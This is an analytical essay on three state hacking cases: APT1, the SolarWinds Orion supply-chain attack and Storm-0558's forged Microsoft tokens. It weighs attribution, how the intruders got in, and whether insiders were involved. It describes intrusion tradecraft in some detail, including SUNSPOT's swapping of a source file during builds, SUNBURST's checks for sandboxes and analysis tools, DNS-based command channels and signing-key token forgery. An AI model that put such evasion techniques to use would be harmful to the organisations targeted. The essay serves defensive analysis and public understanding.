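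Jeffrey Carr, a security consultant, thought there were more than two possibilities. In *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws* (2013), he argued that Mandiant should have listed every plausible explanation and tried to disprove each one, as intelligence analysts do. He pointed out that Pudong has over five million people and that another country could set up a business there and let China take the blame. In a follow-up, *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report* (2013), Carr acknowledged that Mandiant had considered some alternatives, but he also found geographical errors, such as a location described as "across the river" from the unit that was 33 kilometres away.

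The security company Thinkst (2013) objected to how Mandiant had defined the group. Mandiant said that a single technical clue was not enough to attribute an intrusion to APT1, but didn't say how many were. Thinkst asked how many other intrusions Mandiant would have attributed to APT1 if they had led to addresses in Shanghai. If Mandiant used Shanghai addresses to decide which intrusions belonged to the group, it would naturally find that the group was in Shanghai.

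Mandiant had also pointed out that the group's victims were in four of the seven industries that China's Five Year Plan called strategic. The Internet Governance Project's *China, the US and Cybersecurity* (2013) replied that a unit working from the plan would have had no reason to skip the other three. It estimated that 20 to 30 people could have run the servers Mandiant described, while Mandiant inferred dozens of operators and perhaps hundreds. But the paper accepted that an organised group was working from Pudong, probably with at least the government's tacit approval. It left open whether these people were soldiers or, for example, contractors working near the army's buildings.

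FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, released more evidence in May 2014, shortly after the indictment. Security Affairs reported that the 1,905 logins took place during Chinese business hours, with a few at weekends, and that their timing matched data from the Justice Department. Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China* reported FireEye's conclusion that the group either worked normal office hours in China or went to "painstaking lengths" to look as if it did. The login times make Carr's suggestion that another country was responsible less likely, since the impostors would have had to keep to Chinese hours for two years. They do little to resolve the doubt about contractors, who would probably work the same hours as soldiers.

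The American charges are better evidence on that point. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks* identifies the accused as members of Unit 61398. One of them is Wang Dong, a name Mandiant had found on an account belonging to an intruder who called himself UglyGorilla. The government may have had sources that Mandiant lacked, but outsiders can't tell how independent its case was of Mandiant's.

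It is very likely that the group worked from Shanghai with the Chinese state's approval, and probable that it was Unit 61398.

### Routine theft at firms with ordinary defences

Remote theft was routine for this group. It used much the same method and mostly unremarkable techniques for seven years, and could break into new companies while still stealing from old ones. Many victims had the ordinary defences of the time. Some of their VPNs required only a password, and few victims could see large amounts of data leaving. Mandiant reports in the same edition of M-Trends that outsiders had to alert 94% of victims.

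Mandiant doesn't count the companies that the group tried and failed to enter, so such theft may still have been rare among companies as a whole. This omission also makes the report a poor guide to which defences worked.

Mandiant doesn't mention recruited insiders. It can't have ruled them out at every victim, but phishing and stolen passwords explain what its investigators saw, and APT1 had little need to bribe anyone when it could get in by email.

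The pace of 2011 may not have lasted either. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Mandiant found that the groups it had exposed waited about 150 days before returning to their earlier level of activity, and changed their servers to better hide what they were doing. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* later described a notable decline in intrusions by China-based groups from the middle of 2014. Even so, 13 suspected China-based groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

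## SolarWinds: a compromised build system and its victims, 2019–2021

APT1 broke into its victims one by one. Several years later, a Russian group opened a possible way into thousands of organisations at once by tampering with Orion, software they trusted to monitor the machines on their networks. WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* recounts that customers of Orion's maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, expected a routine update with bug fixes and better performance. The updates SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 also contained a backdoor, which the security company FireEye named SUNBURST.

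The intruders inserted their malicious code through SolarWinds' build system. Such a system is one of a software company's most valuable assets, because whoever controls it can run code on customers' machines. The SolarWinds break-in shows how far a state intruder got at one carefully studied firm, while the later intrusions at Microsoft, FireEye and others show what the same group achieved when it started with a foothold.

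The United States and other governments have officially linked the hackers to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, according to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector*. Private security companies took longer to attribute the attack. CrowdStrike, which worked on SolarWinds' investigation, named no known group in its January 2021 analysis. FireEye at first gave the hackers a temporary label and only in May 2022 merged them with APT29, a Russian group it already tracked. The group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, broke into Microsoft again in 2023.

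### The first access

SolarWinds never established how the intruders first got in. In February 2021 SolarWinds' *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations* (2021) gave the likeliest explanations as stolen credentials, a zero-day in another company's application, or both. Three months later SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* listed three candidates:

- a zero-day in another company's application or device;
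- password guessing, such as trying a few common passwords on many accounts;
- deception of staff, such as a phishing message.

The company ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch, but it didn't claim that its list of possible entry routes was complete. Those routes imply very different things about its defences. A zero-day could compromise almost any firm, whereas password guessing works only where someone has chosen a weak password and the login requires only a password.

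SolarWinds also revised its estimate of when the intrusion began. In January 2021, its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May, the company had evidence that the intruders had access to its software development environment and internal systems for at least nine months before October 2019, which would put the start of the intrusion in about January 2019, and perhaps earlier.

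The intruders took over a SolarWinds email account and used it, with automated requests, to get into the accounts of selected staff in business and technical roles. They then used employees' credentials to get into the environment where SolarWinds developed Orion. SolarWinds found suspicious activity in its Office 365 email and document service but no specific flaw there that would explain how the intruders first got in.

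The intruders probably stole source code too, although their tampering with Orion drew nearly all the attention. They collected files that SolarWinds believes contained source code for Orion and other products, and moved files to an intermediate machine, apparently to send them out. SolarWinds couldn't determine what was in the suspected source-code files.

The published findings contain no evidence of a recruited insider. Stolen credentials explain how the intruders reached Orion's development environment, and months of surveillance could explain why they understood it so well. But nobody knows how they got their first password or foothold, so the evidence against inside help is weaker than if investigators had found a phishing email or an exploited flaw.

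### How SUNSPOT swapped a file during the build

The October 2019 version of Orion appears to have contained changes that the intruders made only to test whether they could insert code. Four months later, they were ready to insert the backdoor, using a program that investigators named SUNSPOT.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program from a copy found on a SolarWinds build server. Its creation date was probably 20 February 2020. It posed as a legitimate Windows program and started whenever the server did. Then it worked as follows:

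1. Once a second, SUNSPOT looked for a running copy of MsBuild.exe, a Microsoft tool that developers use to build software.
2. When it found one, it read the tool's instructions from the server's memory to see whether the tool was building Orion.
3. If so, it calculated a digital fingerprint of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and compared it with the fingerprint it expected.
4. If the two matched, it saved a copy of the file and put in its place a version that included SUNBURST, before the build tools had read the original.
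5. When the build ended, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the spare copy.

The fingerprint check helped the intruders avoid detection. If SolarWinds' developers had changed the file in the meantime, the intruders' version might no longer have fitted the rest of the program, and the build might have failed, which developers would have investigated. The intruders also switched off the warnings that their added code could have produced, to avoid drawing developers' attention. They gave SUNSPOT a way to finish its current work and stop on a signal, since killing it midway could have left a partly altered file behind.

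After the Aurora break-ins in 2010, McAfee warned that intruders with access to a source-code repository could alter the code. The group that hacked SolarWinds avoided the repository. SolarWinds found that the hackers had changed nothing there, so a developer reviewing the stored code would have seen only the genuine version. The malicious version existed on the build server for the length of one build.

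The backdoor carried a valid signature because SolarWinds unknowingly compiled the altered code and signed the result. A software signature shows that a file comes from the holder of a signing key and hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the file was clean when it was signed. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one infected file to 24 March 2020.

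By controlling the build, the intruders could get their code signed without stealing SolarWinds' signing key, and neither SolarWinds nor FireEye reports that they stole it. They could get a signature only on code that passed through the company's own process, whereas the key would have let them sign any program on any computer, even after SolarWinds had removed them from its network. SolarWinds still had to replace the certificate that vouched for its signatures. According to *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021), it had also used that certificate for other products, which it re-signed and re-released before the revocation planned for 8 March 2021.

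### How SUNBURST waited and selected victims

A customer who installed the update would have noticed nothing at first. SUNBURST stayed inactive for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days. It then ran a series of checks, which FireEye's analysts described in detail later that December.

The SUNBURST backdoor ran only inside the genuine Orion program, and only on computers that belonged to an organisation's Windows network. It stopped if the network's name was on a short list that included "solarwinds" and several names that looked like test laboratories. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), who analysed the backdoor in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, suspected that these were SolarWinds' own networks and that the intruders wanted to avoid activating it there. If SUNBURST found certain analysis tools, it paused and tried again later. It could also disable some security services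 by changing a setting that took effect at the next restart. The three analysts wrote that such checks helped the backdoor escape detection for seven months.

SUNBURST then contacted the intruders through the domain name system, which computers use to turn internet names into numerical addresses. It requested the address of an invented name under a domain that the intruders controlled. The name contained an encoded form of the victim's network name, so the intruders could identify the organisation from the request alone.

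The reply looked like an ordinary numerical address, but SUNBURST treated certain ranges of addresses as instructions. An address in one range activated it, and addresses in other ranges returned it to waiting or shut it down permanently. The intruders sent victims they wanted to pursue a further reply with the name of a second server. SUNBURST received detailed commands from that server, such as commands to list files, transfer them or start a program. It disguised the traffic as the usage reports that Orion legitimately sends to SolarWinds.

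This arrangement let the intruders concentrate on the victims they chose. It also limited the damage to their operation if one victim caught them, because different victims could connect to different second servers. Eckels and colleagues warned that even where an organisation found SUNBURST switched off, the intruders might already have entered its network and disabled the backdoor after finishing.

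The group used as little malicious software as it could inside a chosen network. It preferred stolen credentials, and once it could log in remotely with them, it removed its backdoors. FireEye found that it mostly connected from IP addresses in the victim's country and gave its servers the names of real machines on the victim's network. It sometimes replaced a legitimate program with one of its own, ran it and put the original back, much as SUNSPOT did with the source file. The group took far more trouble to hide than APT1 had, and FireEye ranked its secrecy among the best it had seen.

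### From 18,000 downloads to about a hundred victims

The most commonly cited figure for the case, 18,000, counts customers who could have been exposed. Later counts are much smaller. Some come from SolarWinds and the trade press, and Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021) cites the US government's figure.

| Number | Who gives it | What it counts |
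|---|---|---|
| Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds | Customers who downloaded an affected version |
| More than 250 | Early reports, cited by Vumetric | Organisations thought to be breached |
| A few hundred | SecurityWeek, January 2021 | Customers of interest to the attackers, who sent them further malicious software |
| About 100 companies and 9 federal agencies | US government, cited by Vumetric | Organisations whose systems the attackers targeted |
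| Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds, May 2021 | Customers whose servers communicated with the intruders' server |

Of the 18,000 customers, those who downloaded the update but didn't install it were never in danger from SUNBURST. Neither were those who installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers. SolarWinds doesn't say how large either group was. It estimated from a sample of directory requests that fewer than 100 customers were hacked through SUNBURST. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, but the government's count is close to its estimate.

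The two counts don't have to agree exactly, because the Orion update was only one of the group's ways into organisations, according to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A count of everyone the group attacked could therefore include organisations that never ran Orion.

On either count, the intruders went further at well under 1% of the customers who had downloaded an infected version. The share is small mostly because the intruders chose few targets, so it does not measure how many customers defended themselves successfully. SUNBURST identified the network it was on, which let the intruders ignore the customers that did not interest them. Cutting a server off from the internet was the only barrier that clearly worked on its own, and it worked whether or not the server's owner knew about the attack.

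### What the intruders reached at technology firms

FireEye lost tools that belonged to its red team, the specialists who attack a client's network with permission to test its defences. A spy can use such tools to break into other organisations and leave traces that look like someone else's. According to Cybersecurity Help's *FireEye reveals global SolarWinds supply chain attack*, FireEye said that none of the tools contained a zero-day exploit, which would have made them more dangerous. The company declined to tell Krebs on Security (2020) when it had learned of the intrusion or roughly when the intruders had started to remove the tools, so there is no public figure for how long they were inside the firm.

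Microsoft found the infected Orion software in its own systems and removed it. On 31 December 2020 it also disclosed unusual activity in a small number of internal accounts, and said that someone had used one of them to view source code in several repositories. That account had no permission to change code, and Microsoft found no changes.

Microsoft attributes the account's activity to the outside intruder, who kept trying to get back in until early January, after the company had secured the accounts. TechTarget, a trade publication, called the account "a presumably rogue internal account", which could suggest a dishonest employee, but nothing in Microsoft's description supports that reading. Microsoft does not say how the intruder got control of the account, or whether the infected Orion software played a part.

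Microsoft's final findings put the first viewing of a source file in late November 2020. In nearly all the repositories that the intruders opened, they looked at only a few files that a search had turned up. In a small number they went further and in some cases downloaded code. Those repositories held small subsets of the code for three products:

- Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, including parts of its security and identity components;
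- Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices;
- Exchange, its email system.

The identity code is comparable to Gaia, the login system that intruders reportedly copied from Google in 2009. But the searches made by Microsoft's intruders suggest that they were mainly looking for passwords, keys and other secrets that programmers might have left in the code. Microsoft forbids this practice and runs automated checks for it. After the intrusion, it checked current and older versions of the repositories and found no live production credentials.

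Microsoft argued that the exposure of source code did not itself increase the risk to its products. Many of its employees can read code from other teams, and the company says it plans its security on the assumption that attackers know the code. Microsoft had an interest in playing down the theft, but its argument is consistent with how it had organised its work. If the argument is right, the stolen code was less closely guarded than the secrets the intruders failed to find. But the intruders could still search the code for bugs, as with Google's login code, and a policy against storing passwords in code does not prevent that.

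The company also said that it had found no evidence of access to production services or customer data. It said the intruders had been unable to obtain privileged credentials, which control other accounts and systems, or to use forged SAML tokens against its corporate domains. These tokens are signed messages that let one service accept a login that another has already checked, and this group was known to forge them.

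All of these are Microsoft's findings about its own systems. The first two are also more cautious than they may sound, because Microsoft could find evidence of access only if its logs had recorded it, and it doesn't describe how complete those logs were. Still, the findings are fairly detailed, and Microsoft volunteered that the intruders had downloaded code as well as viewed it. The barrier between the compromised accounts and Microsoft's live services probably held in this episode.

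Palo Alto Networks, another security company, reported stopping the intruders at an earlier stage. It said its software blocked them from running Cobalt Strike Beacon, a backdoor from a commercial testing kit, on one of its SolarWinds servers. The company sells that software, so it has an interest in crediting it. But the episode shows that a victim could still stop the group after installing the infected update, because the intruders had to take further steps on the server before moving deeper into the network.

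### The phone that gave the campaign away

FireEye discovered the campaign while investigating the intrusion into its own network. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said the first clue was a phone newly registered to a FireEye user's account, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. Many companies require employees to confirm a login on their phone. An intruder who has stolen a password can get past that requirement by registering another phone in the employee's name, but the registration leaves a trace.

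FireEye told SolarWinds about SUNBURST, the malicious code in Orion, on 12 December 2020 and published its findings the next day. Microsoft also told SolarWinds on 13 December that SolarWinds' Office 365 environment had been compromised. Both warnings came at least 23 months after the intruders first entered SolarWinds. The intruders had removed SUNBURST from the build environment in June, six months before anyone at SolarWinds knew about it.

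SolarWinds had earlier chances to catch the intrusion. The test changes of October 2019 raised no alarm. The company later identified two customer support cases that may have been related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security firms, but none of them found the cause of the suspicious activity. The second came in November 2020, a few weeks before FireEye's call, and SolarWinds again did not recognise the backdoor.

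The first case is more informative. If the suspicious activity did come from SUNBURST, three companies investigated it and still missed the backdoor, so SolarWinds' inattention can't be the whole explanation. People who investigate a customer's network tend to look for software that doesn't belong there, but the customer had installed Orion deliberately and SolarWinds had signed it.

Luck also helped the investigators work out what had happened. In TechTarget's *SolarWinds response team recounts early days of attack*, the people who handled the incident described a lucky break with a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. SolarWinds says the group's habits included deleting programs after use and interfering with audit logs, so the investigators could easily have had less evidence to work with.

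### How well SolarWinds guarded its build system

Outsiders don't know how closely SolarWinds guarded its build system, which limits what the case can show about the theft of closely guarded assets. The best clues are the changes the company made afterwards. It began to build its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and to compare the results. To repeat the attack, an intruder would have to break into all three and make the same change in each. SolarWinds also promised to expand and strictly enforce multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It said it would give employees less access, restrict traffic between its internal machines and get better at detecting slow leaks of data.

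These promises suggest that the earlier protections were incomplete, but not that they were unusually poor. SolarWinds described its old build process as common throughout the software industry. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it is true, many other software makers were open to the same attack.

A lawsuit might have settled some of this. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. It alleged that the company had failed to maintain adequate controls and had warned investors only of general, hypothetical risks while serious problems were growing inside it. The SEC had never before sued a computer security executive over a cybersecurity matter, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack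 Lawsuit*.

In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed much of the SEC's case, including the claim that SolarWinds had broken accounting rules in connection with the hack, but let some fraud claims proceed. According to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*, some observers took the wording of the ruling as a sign that those claims had merit, and the SEC at first intended to take them to trial.

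The SEC, SolarWinds and Timothy G. Brown announced a settlement in principle in July 2025. On 20 November they agreed to end the case with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. The SEC said only that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the agreement does not address what may have changed.

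The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit* reports that SolarWinds called the outcome a "welcome vindication". That goes too far, because the SEC did not find that the company's security was good when it dropped the case. The SEC's allegations also remain unproven, since no trial tested either side's evidence. Even a verdict would have dealt mainly with what SolarWinds told investors, because the surviving claims were about fraud.

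### One studied target and many convenient ones

There is strong evidence that the group penetrated SolarWinds deeply. It spent at least nine months inside the company before its test, learned how SolarWinds built one product, and wrote a program solely to tamper with that process. It then altered the product for months without being noticed. Several firms examined the malicious code, and SolarWinds agrees on the main facts, though it had reason to prefer a less embarrassing explanation. How the group first got in is unknown, so there is a small chance it had inside help. It is also unsettled how well the company was defended, which makes it hard to say how a better-protected build system would have fared.

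Tampering with the build also did not require the intruders to move a large amount of data out of SolarWinds, as stealing a large asset would. SUNSPOT had to replace one source file on a server and then restore the original. The intruders' success is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would notice a large transfer.

The firms breached through SolarWinds are weaker evidence that a state can take a particular asset from a particular company. The group entered through a product its victims happened to use, then picked the most interesting victims from a long list. A state that wanted something from one named firm could use this method only if the firm installed the tampered product on a machine with internet access. It could improve its odds by choosing a supplier with the right customers, and Orion's users included Microsoft and FireEye. Even then, the update got the intruders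 only to the first machine. The red-team tools and the source code were deeper in the victims' networks, and Microsoft says the intruders did not reach its production services or privileged credentials.

Microsoft's internal defenses were tested only briefly, however. The intruders opened their first source file there in late November, and within weeks FireEye had exposed the campaign and Microsoft had closed the accounts they were using. By comparison, the same group had spent at least nine months preparing at SolarWinds.

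## Storm-0558: the stolen Microsoft signing key, 2021–2023

After the SolarWinds campaign, Microsoft reported that the intruders had been unable to use forged login tokens against its corporate domains. In the spring of 2023, a different group, Storm-0558, forged tokens with one of Microsoft's own signing keys, and Microsoft's email service accepted them. The group read the mail of American officials who dealt with China, including Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador in Beijing.

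Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 at the time and has called it Antique Typhoon since August 2024. The case is among the best public evidence that a state intruder held one of a technology firm's most valuable assets. But nobody has established how or when the group got the key, so the case is more limited as evidence about remote theft.

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, which the US government published on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The board gathered information from 20 organisations, including victims, government agencies and Microsoft's competitors. It says Microsoft cooperated fully, but it had to rely largely on what the company told it about events inside Microsoft.

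### How a forged token opens a mailbox

Microsoft runs two login systems, each with its own signing keys. One serves consumers with personal accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. The other, Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), serves organisations.

Suppose that Dana, the engineer at the invented payroll firm Marlow, has a personal Outlook.com address and a work mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. When she opens her work mailbox in a browser, this should happen:

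1. Dana proves who she is to the organisations' login system, with her password and perhaps a code from her phone.
2. The login system writes a token that names her and signs it with a private key, which only that system holds.
3. Her browser hands the token to the mail service.
4. The mail service checks the signature with a matching public key, which Microsoft publishes. A public key can confirm a signature but can't make one.
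5. The mail service checks that the key belongs to the organisations' login system and not to the consumer one.
6. The mail service opens Dana's mailbox.

The mail service relies on the signature to tell whether a token is genuine, so a thief who has the private key can forge a token in Dana's name and read her mail without access to her laptop.

Storm-0558 had a private key from the consumer system, which should have let it open only personal mailboxes. The group could also open work mailboxes because Exchange Online did not check which system a key belonged to.

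Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how that happened. In September 2018 the company began publishing the public keys of both systems in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. It updated its instructions on which keys to accept for which accounts, but the code it supplied to programmers for checking signatures tested only whether a signature was mathematically valid. In 2022 the mail system's developers switched to the shared list of keys and added no checks of their own, because they assumed the supplied code did all the necessary checking.

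If those dates are right, a thief who took the key in 2021 couldn't yet have used it in this way to open government mailboxes. The board reports that Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered the flaw but guesses that the group found it by trial and error.

Another flaw helped the group stay logged in. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), the group used a forged token to log in through the browser version of the mail service, which gave it a second token for fetching messages. The flaw let the group renew this second token by presenting an old one. Microsoft describes this flaw and the missing check on keys as two mistakes in different pieces of software, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government* treats them as one.

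### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It delayed this because work to strengthen the consumer key system ran into unexpected difficulties, according to the board.

Microsoft had automated the replacement of keys in its login system for organisations. In its consumer system, designed more than 20 years earlier, staff replaced keys by hand and infrequently. In 2021 that manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It intended to automate replacement there too but had not done so by 2023. It also had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about old keys.

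In July 2023 Microsoft described the stolen key as "inactive", which was only partly correct. Its login system no longer signed new tokens with the key, but its mail services still accepted tokens signed with it. This later helped the investigators, because no Microsoft system was using the key to sign tokens, so any new token with its signature had to be a forgery.

### An engineer's laptop and a captured token

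The group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network two years before the email thefts. Microsoft told the board that the intrusion began at another company.

On 26 March 2020 Microsoft announced that it would buy Affirmed Networks, a firm that worked on 5G and advanced networking, and it completed the purchase four weeks later. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device, and that the group targeted the engineer for expertise in those fields. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which let the compromised device connect to Microsoft's network. Storm-0558 captured an authentication token and replayed it to log in as the engineer.

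Unlike the tokens the group forged in 2023, this one was genuine. Microsoft had issued it to an employee, and it gave the group only that employee's access. According to Microsoft, the group broke in remotely in 2021, and the engineer did not knowingly help. If Microsoft is also right about the motive, the group was interested in 5G and gained a route into Microsoft by luck.

Microsoft places the group's access to its network between April and August 2021, a year or more after the purchase. The board doesn't explain the delay. The group opened documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and seemed to be looking for information about how Microsoft managed its Azure cloud and its identity systems, which handle logins. Microsoft believes the group reached sensitive authentication data.

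Microsoft told the board that it checks acquired firms for intruders where applicable, depending on the risk and the terms of the deal. It did not detect that this laptop was compromised. The board recommends that large companies examine the firms they buy more rigorously, because smaller firms may have weaker security and intruders may target them after a purchase is announced but before it closes.

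No direct evidence links the 2021 intrusion to the stolen key. Microsoft considers a link likely because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 was in its network. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because the group was good at hiding and Microsoft may have missed other intrusions.

### Six weeks of stolen email

Microsoft dates the first use of forged tokens to 15 May 2023. The group ran scripts that could download messages, attachments and whole conversations. It sent its requests through intermediate servers, some of them near the victims, probably to make the traffic look normal.

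The intrusion may have started earlier than the date Microsoft gave. The board heard that Microsoft based that date on logs it ordinarily kept for 30 days. Microsoft learned of the intrusion on 16 June, when the State Department reported unusual access to its mailboxes, so 30 days of logs would have reached back only to the middle of May.

Microsoft at first wrongly assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices, as it had in 2021. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, especially iPhones and other Apple mobile devices. Microsoft's analysts noticed that the intruders' access did not match any tokens in the company's records. On 26 June they found that the intruders' tokens were signed with the 2016 consumer key.

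Microsoft says it blocked the group in stages between 26 June and 3 July, and replaced the key on 29 June. The board's timeline lists the key as invalidated on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with the board's statement that Microsoft discovered the key's role on 26 June. Microsoft's dates are more likely to be right.

The group got into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft had reported about 25 organisations in July 2023, and the board's lower number reflects later investigation. The 22 included government agencies and three think tanks. Outside the United States, the victims included four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

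Storm-0558 downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. TRT World's *China hackers stole 60,000 emails from US State Department*, a Reuters report, cites a Senate staffer who said the emails came from 10 accounts and all but one of the account holders worked on East Asia and the Pacific. But the board's figures for the department add up to 13 accounts. Several account holders were preparing for the secretary of state's visit to Beijing that June.

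Some victims found it hard to tell what had happened. Microsoft emailed US Representative Don Bacon to tell him to change his password. He thought the email looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password himself, which would not have kept out an intruder who could forge tokens. A month later, the FBI told him that someone had broken into his account.

The group could have taken far more. The board found that the stolen key and the missing check together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account. Shir Tamari of the security company Wiz argued that the key might also have opened SharePoint, Microsoft's Teams chat service and customers' own applications. The board agreed that the key could have worked beyond email. Microsoft is confident from its logs that the group used it only for email, and thinks the group held back to avoid detection. The number of victims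 therefore depended more on the group's choices than on Microsoft's defences.

### Forty-six hypotheses and a mistaken explanation

Storm-0558 almost certainly had the key. The forged tokens were signed with it, and Microsoft's login system had not issued them. Microsoft also obtained the program that the group used to sign tokens. After invalidating the key, the company saw the group try and fail to make new tokens with it. CISA reproduced the rest of the group's method in a test but could not forge a token without the key.

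The board reports that Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key. In one, the group had a quantum computer that could break the cryptography, so it could work out the key without stealing it. In another, an insider stole the key while Microsoft was creating it. For each hypothesis, teams tried to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could not occur in the same way now, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

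Microsoft (2023) had disclosed the campaign in July without explaining the theft, and later added a note that its technical investigation "has concluded". In an explanation published on 6 September 2023, the company said that part of the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a file recording what a program had in memory when it failed. The dump should not have contained the key, but a timing fault caused the key to be included. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production environment to the corporate network's debugging environment, where engineers investigate crashes. Microsoft's scanning tools failed to detect the key there. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account with access to that environment.

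This account was detailed and believable, and the press repeated it. Infosecurity Magazine reported as fact that the key had leaked into the dump. Microsoft had said the same and hedged only on the last step, the theft itself, which it called "the most probable mechanism" because it no longer had logs that would show it.

Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had no dump with the key in it. It corrected the account on 12 March 2024.

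| Point | Microsoft in September 2023 | Microsoft in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The key in the dump | The dump contained the key | Microsoft has not found a dump that contains it |
| The timing fault | It let the key into the dump | It affected only whether the dump could leave the secure environment |
| Moving the dump | Consistent with the standard process | Not prohibited at the time, so it could have happened |
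| The theft | Probably from the dump, through the engineer's account | Probably from a debugging environment, through an engineering account, after operational errors let the key out |

The correction removed the evidence for Microsoft's story, but the company still calls the story's outline its "leading hypothesis". The board, however, reports that Microsoft had come to see the crash dump as no more probable than other explanations. The two statements may be compatible, since the key could have left the secure environment in some other file, but there is no direct evidence for that either. Neither account explains why an engineer hired for 5G work could reach an environment that might hold material from the consumer login system.

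Microsoft also took four months to publish a correction after telling the board in November 2023 that its September account was inaccurate. It did so only after repeated questions from the board, as the review was ending. Early in the review it had called the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed the account would have thought that Microsoft had found the weakness and fixed it.

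Microsoft does not appear to have established anything more since. *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on its security work, still refers to the methods "that we suspect the actor used". As of June 2026, Microsoft had not updated its account of the theft since the correction of March 2024.

It is also unknown whether the group took other keys. After Microsoft blocked the 2016 key, the group went back to phishing, which Microsoft took as a sign that the group had no usable keys left. But Microsoft had by then revoked every consumer key that was valid at the time of the intrusion, so any others the group had stolen from the consumer system would also have stopped working.

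### Whether an insider took the key

Microsoft investigated whether a malicious insider took part in the 2023 intrusion and found no evidence that one did. It told the board that it believed insider involvement was still unlikely. The board attributes both statements to Microsoft and doesn't give its own judgement.

These statements are much weaker than proof that someone stole the key remotely. Microsoft did not have the logs to determine how or when the key left its systems. It found no record of anyone copying the key over the network and no sign of a break-in at the signing system, so the missing evidence counts no more against an insider than against a remote thief.

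The theft could have happened at any time between the key's creation in 2016 and its use in 2023, and many people may have joined and left the company in those years. A signing key is short enough to write on a scrap of paper and carry out of the building. Microsoft says it runs background checks on employees with access to production, which makes a dishonest employee less likely but doesn't rule one out. Microsoft also had some interest in how the theft was explained, although it isn't obvious which explanation would have embarrassed it more.

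Remote theft is more likely than theft by an insider, although no investigator has traced it from start to finish. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, was looking for material on logins, and controlled an account that may have been able to reach the key. The group was known for phishing and token theft, and no public evidence suggests that it recruited staff. The insider explanation requires another person, of whom there is no trace.

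The Storm-0558 case is strong evidence that a state group can obtain a major technology firm's signing key, but only moderate evidence that it can do so without inside help. If Microsoft's leading hypothesis is right, the evidence is weaker in one further respect, because the group never broke into the place where Microsoft guarded the key but found a copy that Microsoft had let out by mistake.

Microsoft has since tried to reduce the risk from insiders. Virtualization Review (2024) describes a redesign in which no person takes part in creating or distributing signing keys, so that an engineer who was dishonest or under threat couldn't copy them. A company would want this protection whatever it believed about the 2023 breach, so the change doesn't suggest that Microsoft suspected an insider.

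### The suspected links to Aurora and RSA

In July 2023 Microsoft said with moderate confidence that Storm-0558 was based in China and pursued espionage. The group's activity between April and July that year matched Chinese office hours, Monday to Friday. The FBI and CISA judged the campaign consistent with a highly sophisticated state group, and the board describes Storm-0558 as affiliated with the Chinese government. China denied any involvement, TRT World reported.

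The group may have a much longer history of attacking login systems. Google's threat analysts linked it to Aurora and to the 2011 break-in at RSA, which made SecurID, a system in which users confirm a login with a changing code. The board says the intruders at RSA stole secret keys used to generate those codes, on which tens of millions of people relied.

One group may have carried out the reported thefts of Google's login source code, then RSA's secret keys, and finally a Microsoft signing key. If so, it persistently pursued one kind of target, and Microsoft had more than a decade's warning of what the group wanted.

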